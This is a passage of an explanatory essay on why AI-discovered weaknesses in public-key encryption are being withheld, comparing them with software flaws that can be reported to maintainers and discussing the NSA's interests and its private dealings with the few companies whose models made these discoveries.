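The most obvious difference is that the withheld weaknesses affect systems in use and are hard to repair. When Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws, Anthropic could report each one to the software's maintainers. No company maintains the mathematics behind public-key encryption, so the only real remedy is for millions of organisations to replace it. Publishing a weakness tells attackers about it years before many of those organisations will be ready.

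The information is also unusually easy to steal and use. A mathematical shortcut for breaking encryption might fit in a few pages, while a spy who steals a model's weights has to copy an enormous file and then find the computers to run it. A foreign intelligence service would have people who could understand the shortcut, though they might still need a great deal of computing power to carry out the attack.

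The NSA also has its own interest in secrecy, since a weakness that only it knew about could help it spy, and would lose most of that value if published. None of the reports gives this as a reason for the pauses, but someone at the agency has probably thought of it. The agency also understands the work, and VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. In 2019, no agency had comparable knowledge of machine-written fake news, or as much to lose from it.

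Asking was also easy, because only a few companies had models good enough to make these discoveries, and they had gone to the government themselves. In the 1970s the NSA had to deal with professors who had little reason to please it. In 2026 it could talk privately to three companies that all needed the government's goodwill to release their next models, and the public heard nothing about it for months.
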